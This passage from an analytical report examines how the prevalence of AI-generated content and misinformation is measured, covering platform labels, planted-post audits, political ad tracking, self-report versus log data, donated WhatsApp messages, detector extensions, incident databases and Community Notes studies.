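Meta doesn't seem to have published a newer version of its figure, and there can't be a comparable one for the US because Meta has replaced its third-party fact-checking programme there with Community Notes, which users write and rate. The November 2026 midterms were the first nationwide vote since the change. Meta's public record of the notes is a dashboard that links to about 40 of them from the previous 24 hours, which can't replace the old denominator.

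Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that between 1 and 29 October 2024, users viewed "AI info" labels on over 360 million pieces of content on Facebook and over 330 million on Instagram. They viewed these labels more than 380 billion times on Facebook and more than a trillion times on Instagram. This was the month before the US election, when Meta says AI accounted for under 1% of fact-checked misinformation. These figures are compatible because most AI-generated content isn't misinformation and most of it never reaches a fact-checker.

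But the label count can't be turned into a prevalence without the total number of posts or views. It also depends on Meta's labelling rules. Meta adds a label when the uploader discloses AI use or when it detects a technical marker in the file, so the count misses AI content that has neither. On Facebook, people clicked on a label or took a similar action about once for every 15,000 label views. Compare the Cloud's *Seven Major Platforms Have Independently Moved to Demote AI-Generated Content* reports that TikTok has labelled more than three billion videos, but this running total has no denominator either.

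The platform statistic closest to a proper prevalence is YouTube's published violative view rate, the share of views that go to videos breaking its rules. YouTube estimates it by having reviewers check a sample of the videos people watched. This is a better sampling method than any outsider can use, because YouTube can draw from every view. But the rate counts only rule violations, so it excludes harmless AI-generated content and any false claim, such as one about honey, that breaks no rule. If YouTube relaxed a rule, the rate would fall even if nothing in the feed changed. So a very low violative view rate doesn't contradict Science Feedback's 12% for YouTube.

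Companies also file transparency reports under European law, but these describe what a company did more than what remained on its service, and they often give little detail about the company's actions. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an analysis of the reports in which 40% of the actions had an unclear geographic scope and 68% had no measure of their outcome.

### Testing labels with planted posts

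Auditors who post AI-generated content themselves don't have to guess which posts are AI-generated. In 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos over three weeks on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. It then checked whether the platforms labelled them. They labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its in-app tool.

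The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator found that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of what it posted, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

Much of the difference in labelling came from which AI tool made the file. Many AI companies attach Content Credentials, a technical record of how a file was made that platforms can read, to their files. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. Meta's own AI tool did not seem to add these records to its images. An overall score such as 67% therefore depends on how many files from each tool the auditor posted.

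A planted-post audit measures how often a platform labels AI content, and it does so more reliably than any test that depends on spotting fakes, because the auditor knows where each file came from. It doesn't measure how common AI content is. It also doesn't measure how often authentic content is wrongly labelled unless the auditor posts authentic photographs too, and Indicator's published results don't include any. This omission matters more now that YouTube has begun to label videos automatically. EMARKETER's *YouTube’s automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust* warns brands that labels may appear on videos with little or no AI content. YouTube made the change after the March audit, so its score of about half is probably out of date.

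Someone who wants to deceive people can choose a tool that leaves no markers, or remove them. Indicator used mainstream tools, so its hit rates are probably higher than those for deceptive material. The SIMODS sample is consistent with this, as 16.5% of its misleading AI-generated posts had labels. However, it counted only posts that fact-checkers had recognised as AI-generated, and it covered a different period and different platforms.

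Label counts and hit rates can't be reliably combined to estimate how much AI-generated content a platform carries. Instagram labelled 330 million pieces of content in one month of 2024, and Indicator found in 2026 that it labelled 14% of the AI-generated images tested. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 2.3 billion, but the figures come from different years. The 330 million also includes posts whose creators disclosed AI use, while the 14% depends on the mix of tools Indicator chose. The calculation would work only if an auditor measured the hit rate on a random sample of real AI-generated posts from the same month, and such a sample is hard to find.

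### Political advertisements

Paid political advertising leaves a much better record than ordinary posts. On Meta's platforms, for instance, political advertisers must get authorised and say who paid, and Meta keeps their ads in a public library for seven years. Commercial trackers also log television advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project, which analyses US political advertising, has data on broadcast, cable, radio, satellite and streaming ads, and on digital ads on Meta, Google, Snapchat and X. It can estimate roughly what each ad cost to run, so it can measure spending as well as count ads, and spending is a rough guide to exposure.

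During the 2026 midterms, the Wesleyan Media Project began counting ads that AI had generated or enhanced. It published the first figures in May in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and updated them in September in *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) reported the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, and Deck (2026) gave a total after the election in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*.

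| Published in 2026 | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million |
| mid-October | 220 | at least $137 million |
| 12 November | not given | $187 million |

Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* put all spending on political ads at almost $3 billion by 9 August. The $80 million identified by early September is a little under 3% of that total, compared with about 1% in May. Both shares are approximate because the dates and the races covered don't match exactly.

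These figures are also minimums. The project found the ads by following news reports, searching for AI disclaimers and watching for deepfakes and AI visuals in its own tracking. It could easily miss an ad with AI-generated background footage, no disclaimer and no press coverage. Part of the growth since May may therefore come from the project getting better at finding ads, though that is unlikely to explain most of a ninefold rise in spending.

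Spending on AI-generated ads clearly rose a great deal from 2024, but the size of the increase is much less certain. Deck reports that spending was more than 3,000 times higher than in the previous cycle, when the total was about $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). With a base that small, a few missed ads could greatly change the multiple. If the 2024 figure had overlooked $1 million of AI ads, the multiple would be about 180.

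Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, reported that more than 70% of the AI videos did not disclose the use of AI. Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute many of these omissions to differences between state laws. The true undisclosed share is probably above 70%, because the researchers searched specifically for disclaimers, which made ads that disclose AI use easier to find. The search method's effect on the party split is harder to judge. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. Journalists may have covered one side's ads more, but uneven coverage is unlikely to explain a gap that wide.

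These figures count AI use, and some of that use is harmless. The spending figures cover the cost of showing an ad, whether AI fabricated a whole scene or touched up a background. Some of the ads showed things that never happened. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, describes one in which a Republican candidate for governor appeared cheek to cheek with Hillary Clinton. A viewer might take that as a real photograph or as an obvious cartoon, and an ad archive doesn't show which. The archive also omits unpaid posts, including those that campaigns and their supporters publish themselves. The project's list of digital platforms doesn't include TikTok, where SIMODS found the most AI-generated mis/disinformation.

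### What samples of public content leave out

The largest gap in samples of public posts is private communication, such as phone calls with cloned voices and videos forwarded in family chats, where fraud and much sexual abuse take place. Samples also miss some public content. The SIMODS data from Facebook include pages only if they have at least 15,000 likes or followers, and profiles only if they have a verified badge and at least 25,000 followers. The Instagram data have a similar threshold. A false story that spread through thousands of small accounts would therefore hardly appear in the data. Posts that a platform or user deleted before the fact-checkers reached them are also missing, and those may include some of the worst.

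Samples of posts can't show effects on viewers either. The honey video's 61,700 views include views from people who swiped away after a second or laughed at it, along with any who changed their diet or stopped a treatment.

View counts don't identify the viewers. If 6% of the views in a sample went to AI-generated mis/disinformation, every user might see six such posts in every hundred, or a tenth of users might see 60 in every hundred while everyone else sees none. The second case would be far more worrying for the people affected, but it would barely show up in a national survey of what the average person sees. Researchers need records of what individual users saw to tell the two cases apart.

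## Records of what individual users received

Besides data donation, researchers have two ways to record what reached a particular person. A browser extension, a small program that volunteers add to a web browser, logs the posts that appear as they scroll. Screen-capture software takes a picture of the whole screen every few seconds, so it also covers phone apps, which an extension can't record.

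Only these three designs let a researcher compare what someone says they saw with a record of what they received.

### Checking people's answers against logs

Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 66 comparisons of reported and logged media use in general, from 44 studies with about 52,000 participants in total. The correlation between reported and logged use was 0.38, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. People's answers therefore account for only about 14% of the variation in their logged use (0.38 squared). Someone who reports more use than another person probably does use more, but the answer is a poor guide to how much.

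In 49 comparisons of averages, people overstated their use in 23 and understated it in 23, and only three averages came within 5% of the log. The pooled estimate was 21% too high, with an interval from 6% too low to 54% too high. Individual errors partly cancel out in an average, so individuals were probably further off than these figures. People tended to overstate durations and understate counts, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) cites the same pattern among Facebook users, who overestimated their time on the site and underestimated their visits.

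Surveys mostly overstate how much news people get. In *Comparing Estimates of News Consumption from Survey and Passively Collected Behavioral Data*, Konitzer, Allen and colleagues (2021) checked polls by Gallup and Pew against data from companies that track browsing and television viewing. In Gallup's poll, 41% of US adults said they got at least "a fair amount" of news from links on social media. The tracking data suggested that at most 23% followed such a link on two or more days a month, and 9% on five or more. Pew's survey understated overall Facebook use, at 68% compared with 83% in the tracking data. Konitzer and colleagues think people overstate what they feel they ought to do and understate what they feel they shouldn't. The tracking data also showed the share of Facebook users who got news there falling from 38% to 28% between 2016 and 2018, while Pew's survey showed no change.

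Over-reporting may not explain the whole gap, because the tracking data counted clicks on news links and people can get news from a headline without clicking. The tracked people and the survey respondents were also different samples, so comparing them can't show which respondents answered wrongly. In *How Accurate Are Survey Responses on Social Media and Politics?*, Guess, Munger and colleagues (2018) matched individuals' answers to their own Twitter and Facebook data from the 2016 US campaign. The answers and the data correlated on average, but many individual answers were inaccurate.

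The accuracy of survey answers also depends on the kind of content. *Testing the Reliability of Survey and Tracking Data on News Consumption* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a conference talk by Milin Zhang about a study that tracked the browsing of nearly 700 German residents and surveyed them repeatedly. Their answers agreed strongly with the browsing logs for mainstream political information, but much less for alternative media.

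Logs also contain errors. Some tracking tools count an app running in the background as active use, and tracking misses what people do on untracked devices. According to Pew Research Center's *The promise and pitfalls of using passive data to measure online news consumption* (2020), people with untracked devices were more likely to have survey answers and logs that didn't match.

None of these studies covered AI-generated content. People who misjudge their hours on Facebook still know when they are using it, but they may not recognize AI-generated content when they see it, which adds another source of error to self-reports.

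A personal record could separate errors of recognition from errors of memory. Suppose a volunteer's record for one week holds 1,000 posts, 50 of them AI-generated, and she reports in a survey that she saw about ten. When researchers show her the posts again, she picks out 20 of the 50 along with 19 authentic ones, a hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. She judges 39 posts to be AI-generated when asked about each one, so most of the gap between 39 and ten comes from forgetting, or from not having wondered about the posts at the time.

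### Donated WhatsApp messages

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipients can read them, so outsiders cannot sample them. *WhatsApp Explorer* (2024) describes a tool that lets users donate their messages. In *Generative AI and Political Discourse*, Garimella used donated messages to look for AI-generated content in rural India. About 400 people from three villages shared over a million messages from more than 1,000 groups. He selected just over 2,000 that WhatsApp had marked "forwarded many times" between August and October 2023. WhatsApp uses this label for messages at least five forwards away from their original sender.

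Coders checked these items by hand and found fewer than a dozen that were AI-generated, or about half of one per cent. Examples included pictures falsely presented as showing a new railway station in Ayodhya, a muscular Hindu monk making hateful remarks about Muslims, and an inspirational video. The share that was both AI-generated and deceptive was therefore smaller.

The coders may have missed some AI-generated items, but such items probably still made up a small share of what was circulating. Since the coders flagged only 0.5% of all items, their false-alarm rate can't have been much higher than that, far below any rate in the laboratory tests. People this reluctant to answer "AI" usually miss many AI-generated items. If the coders were as skilled as the observers in the portrait test (a d′ of 2.1) and wrongly flagged one authentic item in 1,000, they would have caught only about 16% of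 the AI-generated items. The true share would then have been about 3%.

That estimate can't be extended to text, because the coders found no AI-written messages. Garimella suggests that Hindi text generation was still at an early stage, or that people can't distinguish AI-written text from human writing. The sample also covers only widely forwarded items, about 0.2% of what people donated. He reasonably argues that any fake that spread widely would appear in it, but it would miss a cloned voice sent to one family. The donors were a convenience sample, and image generators have improved a great deal since 2023.

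Garimella concludes that generative AI was not a primary tool of electoral influence in India, and that the ruling party's established network for distributing content mattered more. A count of items supports the claim that AI-generated content was rare, but it can't show what influenced voters, because nobody measured how the data donors reacted to any message.

A much larger donated record covers India's 2024 general election. *Large-Scale Multimodal Content Analysis and Annotation with Vision-Language Models*, by Nemani and Garimella, uses 5.5 million messages donated by 3,127 people in about 100 places in the state of Uttar Pradesh. Coders labelled 16,379 of the messages for misleading claims, hate, politics and other subjects, but they had no label for AI-generated content. The study therefore has no figure to compare with the one from 2023, although researchers could still add the label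 if they have kept the files.

The results also show some difficulties that such a count would face. About 65% of the political content was images or video, so a detector that reads only text would miss most of it. The "forwarded many times" mark appeared on 10.3% of political videos but only 1.1% of political text messages, so a sample of viral items over-represents video. At least three coders judged each message and could scroll through the surrounding chat first, but their agreement on most labels was only between 0.3 and 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Whether AI made a picture is a more factual question than whether a remark is hateful, but the Reddit puzzles suggest that people would disagree about that too.

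### A million posts seen through a browser extension

Pangram, the detection company behind one of the 2026 polls, released a Chrome extension in April 2026 that labels posts as human-written or AI-generated while people scroll. Some users agreed to share their results, and on 9 July the company published an analysis of 1,002,627 posts from LinkedIn, Medium, Substack, X and Reddit. According to PPC Land, Pangram's detector classed 13.8% of them as AI-generated. The Decoder gives the shares by length:

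| Platform | Fully AI-generated, 50 to 250 words | Fully AI-generated, over 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30% | 41% |
| Medium | 28% | 31% |
| X | 9% | 29% |
| Substack | 12% | 10% |
| Reddit | 3% | 13% |

In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, said that nobody had really studied how much AI content people see. Pangram's extension comes closer to measuring this than a crawl of the web, which includes pages nobody reads. But Pangram counted each post only once, however many of its users saw it, so the 13.8% is the AI share of distinct posts that reached at least one user. Pooling the posts also hides how unevenly AI-generated content was spread across users.

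The overall figure also depends on which sites these users visit. LinkedIn accounted for about a third of the posts and 62% of those flagged, so the rate on the other four platforms together was about 8%. The analysis leaves out Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, all images and video, and any post under 50 words.

Spero thinks the result is a lower bound, because people who install an AI detector probably dislike AI-generated posts and mute the accounts that publish them. But people may also install one because their feeds are full of such posts, and the published figures can't show which effect is larger. The extension may also change the feeds it records. In Watkins's *How An AI Detector Made Me Trust People Less*, a user describes a week in which he stopped reading and responding to posts and looked at the labels instead. Platforms choose what to show partly based on what people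 respond to, so this change could alter what he saw next. A version that logged posts without showing labels would avoid this problem.

Pangram puts its false-alarm rate at one in 10,000. A 2025 University of Chicago study gives some outside support for a low rate. It found practically no errors on medium-length and long passages, according to Columbia Journalism Review, though many of the posts were much shorter. Pew's web study provides a rough check on a related model, Open Pangram, which flagged about 1% of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. If the commercial detector wrongly flagged 1% of human-written posts, the corrected total would still be about 13%. False alarms could matter much more for Reddit replies. The detector classed 98.1% of them as human-written, and a 1% false-alarm rate would account for around half of the remaining 1.9%. Any AI posts the detector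 missed would make the true figures higher.

Pangram also has a commercial stake in the result, and it chose the platforms, the minimum length and the categories. Menlo Ventures raised $9 million for the company in July, the month Pangram published the analysis. Fortune (2026) reported that Substack, one of the five platforms, announced a partnership with Pangram the same month. 404 Media disclosed that Pangram used to advertise on its site. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but it is a good reason to want the same measurement from someone without a commercial stake.

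Kiran Garimella, who led the WhatsApp studies, is now running a study at Rutgers University in which invited US adults install an extension that logs posts of at least 250 characters from their X and LinkedIn feeds. Each participant has an anonymous number, so the team can measure how exposure differs from person to person. It could also compare exposure with survey answers if it collected them. The study has no published results yet. Its participants are not drawn from Pangram's customers, but it still relies on the company's judgement because the server sends every post to Pangram for classification.

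### Consent, phones and the final verdict

People who agree to share their records may differ from those who refuse. People who run scam or hate groups, for example, have an obvious reason to refuse. For the 2024 WhatsApp study, the team recruited in person, in places chosen to match the state's mix of age, religion and caste. Matching can't correct for differences between those who agree and those who refuse within each group. Suppose one person in five agrees, and AI-generated content makes up 5% of what these people receive and 10% of what the others receive. The donated records would give 5% when the true average is 9%, even if the donors matched the state's mix exactly.

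A donated chat also contains messages from people who never agreed to share them. Garimella's team stored no personal information about donors or their contacts and concentrated on much-forwarded items, which are the least private. This protects the donors' relatives, but it leaves out the private messages in which a fraudster would use a cloned voice. Public feeds raise a milder form of this problem. The Rutgers extension records the names and professional headlines of people whose posts appear in a participant's feed, although those people haven't joined the study.

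Phone use is another gap in these records. Konitzer and colleagues point out that a small extension can track desktop browsing, whereas phone use is spread across many apps. They had no individual records from phones, so they had to assume that people go from social media to news at the same rate on both devices. Screen capture would supply much of the missing data, but one picture every five seconds for three hours a day comes to 2,160 pictures per person. A hundred volunteers would produce about 6.5 million in a month, some showing bank balances and private conversations. No team could check that many by eye, and automatic detectors did badly on degraded footage in the crisis-video test.

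The items in a record still have to be classified as AI-generated or authentic, and errors at this stage can be mistaken for the volunteer's errors. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 posts in a person's feed are AI-generated. He recognises 40 of them and never suspects an authentic one. A detector catches 60 of the 100, also without false alarms, and the researchers treat its results as correct. If his successes and the detector's are independent, 24 of his 40 correct answers will match the detector's and the other 16 will look like false alarms. His false-alarm rate will then appear to be 1.7% (16 of the 940 posts the detector did not flag) when it is really zero.

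Researchers can reduce this error by checking a random sample of each record by hand, including posts that the detector passed as authentic. For a photograph, they can look for the original or for other pictures of the same event. For a paragraph on LinkedIn, they can usually only ask the author, who may not want to admit how it was written.

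## Counts of fact-checks, user notes and reported incidents

Surveys, platform samples and personal records all begin with a defined group of people or posts. Fact-checkers, the volunteers who write corrective notes on X and the editors of incident databases begin with cases that somebody has already spotted. Some cases drop out at each step before anyone files them, so the expected count is

count = true cases × share noticed × share judged AI-generated × share reported × share filed

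where each share applies to the cases that passed the step before. Suppose 20,000 harmful AI fakes appear in a country every year, and a year of publicity makes people somewhat better at each step.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful AI fakes | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share that someone notices | 10% | 15% |
| Share of those that they judge AI-generated | 40% | 50% |
| Share of those that they report | 25% | 30% |
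| Share of those that reach the database | 50% | 60% |
| Entries in the database | 100 | 270 |

The count nearly triples even though the number of fakes stays the same. If the number of fakes had fallen by a fifth, the count would still have more than doubled, to 216. Counts can also fall without any drop in harm, because better generators make fakes harder to recognise and editors lose interest in repetitive cases such as celebrity investment scams.

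The formula leaves out authentic items that people wrongly judge to be AI-generated. Titles in the AI Incident Database often include words such as "reportedly" and "purportedly" because its editors work from news reports, so some entries may not involve AI at all.

### What each database lists

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and its editors combine all the reports about one event into a single numbered incident.

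The OECD's monitor uses automated systems instead of editors. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents (which caused harm), hazards (which could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. Another model compares summaries and merges events that look alike.

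Three smaller projects are more specialised. AIAAIC (AI, algorithmic and automation incidents and controversies) is an independent repository. Academic researchers built the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database to study fabricated political media. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, and has no cases of its own.

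| Database | What gets in | Source of cases | What one entry is |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Harm or near-harm from AI in use | News reports that the public submits or editors find | An event, with the reports about it |
| OECD monitor | Actual harm, or a plausible risk of it | News articles sorted by language models | A cluster of articles |
| AIAAIC | Incidents and controversies, including ones about simpler algorithms | Mainly public reporting | An incident or a controversy |
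| Political Deepfakes Incidents Database | Political deepfakes and cruder manipulations, harmful or not | Mainly social media and news | An image or video |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Whatever is in the AI Incident Database | The AI Incident Database | The same incident, with ratings for type and severity of harm |

The total in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* rose from about 17,048 in mid-September 2026 to about 19,565 on 2 December, an average of about 33 a day. The AI Incident Database added 148 incidents between May and July, or 1.6 a day.

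Much of that twentyfold gap comes from the rules for what counts as an entry. Of 17 entries that the OECD monitor listed for 1 December, six were hazards, including a forecast that AI could crash the price of gold and a plan to put a data centre in orbit. Only five of the 17 concerned fabricated content. Incidents and hazards are also hard to separate for this kind of harm. A fake picture of an Egyptian actress in poor health counted as an incident because it had caused public concern, while the Bangladesh Army's warning about AI-generated falsehoods already in circulation counted as a hazard.

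An entry can also cover events of almost any scale. One covers the pictures of the actress. Another covers a criminal syndicate in Taiwan that used AI voice-changing to defraud more than 20,000 people. A third, the OECD's *Dramatic Surge in Deepfake AI Harms in 2025* (2025), records an article about a year's growth in deepfakes as a single incident.

Duplicates push the total up. The monitor collects articles about an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to be counted as separate events. On 1 December a breach of Canadian government networks seems to have appeared twice, once by itself and once in an entry that combined it with a hacking test in Britain.

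### Trends in reporting and trends in harm

Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, reports that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI.

The number of incidents has grown, but the OECD says incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, which fits the idea that attention drives much of the rise. The falling share doesn't show that harm has fallen, because news on other topics, such as AI companies' stock prices, also lowers it. The OECD also replaced its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older entries, so comparisons across that date need care.

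Editors' research can change a count even more than journalists' interest does. In the AI Incident Database, political and civic manipulation rose from 16 new entries between February and April 2026 to 25 between May and July. But 14 of the 25 came from Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, and without them the category would have fallen to 11. According to Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, reports about AI-generated media around Kosovo's election prompted editors to search back through local coverage. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

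Atherton spent part of the previous quarter searching Balkan and other Southeastern European news and fact-checks. The searches added a manipulated 2023 video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić and several Bulgarian medical scams from 2024, all of which had been missing from the record. Similar scams in other languages are probably still missing, so a map of the entries would make English-speaking countries look unusually badly affected.

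Editors add old cases, so the date of an entry is a poor guide to when the harm happened. Of the first 122 incidents added between May and July, only 41 happened in those months, according to the dates in the database, and one is dated 2020. Totals for past years therefore keep growing. TechRound reported 346 incidents for 2025, while RockCyber, a security company, cites 362 from a later publication, the 2026 AI Index. Comparing a recent year with an older one tends to hide growth because the recent year's record is less complete. Counting incidents by the date editors added them avoids that problem, but the count then rises whenever editors clear a backlog.

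### The missing severity

Most counts give every incident equal weight, whether it ruined someone's life or produced an embarrassing picture. Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT, built the tracker partly to fix this. It rates each incident's harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) calls it a proof of concept, and Booth reported in January 2026 that the researchers had not fully validated it. The model can also rate only what journalists reported. An analysis by the AI Incident Database lists missing information on costs among its limitations.

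Booth reports that cases of AI-generated misinformation in the tracker fell in 2025, but cases of malicious use, which include scams and deliberate disinformation, had grown eightfold since 2022. A reader who saw only the misinformation category could conclude that deceptive AI content was in decline.

According to MIT, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of reported incidents. TechRound reports a similar share, with deepfakes involved in 179 of 346 incidents. Both figures come from the AI Incident Database, so any bias in how it collects incidents affects them equally.

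### What fact-checkers choose to check

Full Fact suspected that AI was involved in four of the fact-checks it published in November 2024 and in at least 27 in October 2025. *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) presents these figures as an anecdotal sign of change, not a rigorous count. In October 2026, *What's the harm?* (2026) reported that AI-generated false content made up nearly a quarter of everything Full Fact checks.

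Two of these numbers are monthly counts and the third is a share, so they don't form a single trend. Full Fact published just over 750 fact-checks and related pieces in 2025, or about 63 a month. If October 2025 was a typical month, that month's count of 27 would be about 43% of its output, well above the "nearly a quarter" of a year later. October 2025 may have been unusually busy, or "suspected" AI involvement may be a broader category than AI-generated false content. Either way, the figures support a large rise between 2024 and 2025, but the trend since then is unclear.

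Fact-checkers also usually choose claims that are spreading, important or possible to verify. Their capacity is limited, so a team that publishes 63 pieces a month can't report more than 63 AI fakes, even if the number in circulation grows a hundredfold.

A better question, taken from the title of Full Fact's October article, is how many of these fakes do harm. The fullest answer is in *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, Full Fact's study with the University of Westminster. It covers 112 AI-generated or AI-altered items, including false statements by chatbots, that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The researchers assessed the harm each item could cause, from financial loss to social unrest.

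The researchers judged that 94 of the items (84%) created a substantially false understanding, but only 46 (41%) had a substantive potential to contribute to a specific harm. The other 66 had little or none. Most of the harms they identified were broad, such as effects on political attitudes, which are the hardest to verify. The harm figures are the researchers' judgements of potential, not counts of people who lost money or joined a riot.

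The study's 112 chosen examples can't establish its opening claim that more people in the UK are exposed to more AI-generated falsehoods than ever before, though the claim is plausible. Full Fact says the set is not exhaustive. The 41% can't be applied to all AI fakes either, since fakes that nobody thought worth collecting are probably less harmful on average.

### Two studies of notes on X

On X, a volunteer's Community Note appears under a post only if raters who tend to disagree with one another find it helpful. X publishes all the notes, so researchers can study far more cases than any team of fact-checkers could produce.

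Drolsbach and Pröllochs (2025), in *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, examined 91,452 posts whose notes had earned a "helpful" rating between January 2023 and January 2025. They used a language model to identify notes that referred to AI-generated content. It flagged the notes on 4,577 posts, or 5%.

To check the model, three research assistants each judged 400 of the posts. They called 75% of the posts in the model's AI group AI-generated, but also 22% of the posts in the other group. Since the other group makes up 95% of the data, about 25% of all posts would be AI-generated if the assistants were right, five times the published figure. The assistants often disagreed with one another (their agreement score was 0.32, near the bottom of the WhatsApp coders' range), so many of the posts they flagged in the other group were probably false alarms. The published 5%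 is reliable only if most of them were.

For *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) built a larger collection called CONVEX. They started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026 that flagged a post as misleading, whether or not raters found the notes helpful. They kept the notes that mentioned an image or video and whose posts were still online. They then sorted the posts into three groups using keywords and an AI model that can process images.

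| | Images (66,135) | Videos (86,131) |
|---|---|---|
| Real media with a misleading caption or context | 60.2% | 75.6% |
| Edited media | 23.3% | 9.3% |
| AI-generated media | 16.3% | 12.8% |

Manual checks agreed with 91% of the labels for AI-generated images and 92% to 95% of the labels for the other two groups of images. If those rates hold for all the images, the true share that is AI-generated is between about 15% and 21%, depending on how many of the mislabelled images in the other two groups were AI-generated.

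Drolsbach and Pröllochs included posts without pictures, but that explains little of the gap between 5% and these figures. About 93% of their AI-generated posts contained media, against roughly 70% of the rest, so leaving out posts without media would raise the AI share only to about 6.5%. CONVEX has a narrower filter, because the note had to mention an image or video. That would often exclude a post with a genuine photograph and a false statistic, which raises the AI share among the remaining posts.

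Timing also matters, because CONVEX includes all of 2025, when notes about AI-generated media grew quickly, especially for videos. Labelling matters too. Chrysidis and colleagues found that about 40% of notes on AI-generated images did not explicitly mention AI, so Drolsbach and Pröllochs's model, which used only the notes, could have missed many such posts. The restriction to helpful notes probably has the opposite effect. In CONVEX, raters reached agreement on a note for 36% of AI-generated videos and about 30% of other videos, and they more often found the notes on AI-generated videos helpful.

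Neither study measures prevalence on X, because both calculate the AI share only from misleading posts that volunteers chose to write about. If volunteers lost interest in misleading sports photographs, the AI share would rise even if what people saw stayed the same. Chrysidis and colleagues cite research in which the most active tenth of contributors wrote roughly 58% of notes, so the interests of fairly few people shape the data. The roughly 21,800 AI-generated items in CONVEX are 14% of its images and videos, but 1.2% of the 1.8 million notes from which the dataset was built. The 1.2% figure is a minimum, since many posts had disappeared.

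Contributors also rely on AI tools to decide what is AI-generated. Grok, X's own chatbot, is the AI system named most often in CONVEX notes, and many of the mentions are links to its answers. Full Fact found in 2025 that Grok had wrongly dated an authentic police video to 2020, so some notes may repeat a chatbot's mistake.

### Do AI-generated posts spread further?

Both studies found that AI-generated posts were more likely to go viral than other misleading posts. In CONVEX, AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the top 1% of posts by likes, reposts and replies as among all flagged images. The ratio for videos was 1.25. AI-generated images made up 16% of flagged images, so they would make up about 25% of the viral ones. Real images with misleading captions would still make up more than half.

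This comparison can mislead because of how posts enter the data. Suppose one in 100 posts goes viral, whether AI-generated or miscaptioned. Volunteers write notes on every viral post, on half of the smaller miscaptioned posts and on a quarter of the smaller AI-generated ones, which are harder to recognise. Among posts with notes, 3.9% of the AI-generated ones will be viral, compared with 2.0% of the miscaptioned ones, even though the true rates are equal.

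Two other results in CONVEX fit this explanation. AI-generated videos received their first note after a median of 11.3 hours, compared with 9.1 hours for miscaptioned ones, and attracted fewer notes each. The difference in spread may still be real, but testing it would require a sample of posts that doesn't depend on who noticed them.

The evidence that miscaptioned media outnumber AI-generated media is stronger. Only a very large number of overlooked AI-generated posts could overturn a ratio of almost six to one among videos, though the ratio is probably smaller for the most recent months. Full Fact, using different methods in a different country, also concluded that misleading use of genuine information is more common than fabrication, according to Gulf Today's *AI deepfakes raise serious concerns for UK democracy* (2026).

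### What these sources do best

A count of reported cases is a poor measure of how much harm occurs, but the cases are often the first evidence of a new kind of harm, one that pollsters probably would not have thought to ask about. The AI Incident Database lists two Florida households, in January and April 2026, that received AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs along with a demand for money to pay the vet. In South Korea, an apparently AI-generated image misled authorities searching for an escaped wolf. A woman in Florida reportedly went to jail after her former boyfriend submitted an AI-fabricated screenshot of a text message as evidence.

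Case reports also describe how a deception worked. Atherton noticed that scammers reuse one template across borders but fill it with locally trusted faces, such as a well-known cardiologist in Kosovo. This can help a hospital or broadcaster decide what to warn people about, and a national percentage wouldn't include it.

Incident databases can even capture doubt about authentic content. In one entry, Grok reportedly called the Israeli prime minister's proof-of-life video a deepfake. This qualifies because an AI system made the error, so a case where a politician dismisses a real recording as AI-generated without using any AI may not qualify.

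For early warning, speed matters more than completeness. The OECD's software picks up events within one to four days, while a survey takes weeks and an academic study of user notes can take a year. A sensible use of the databases is to watch for the first few cases of a new type, then design a survey question or a sample to measure how common it is.

### Estimating missed cases from two lists

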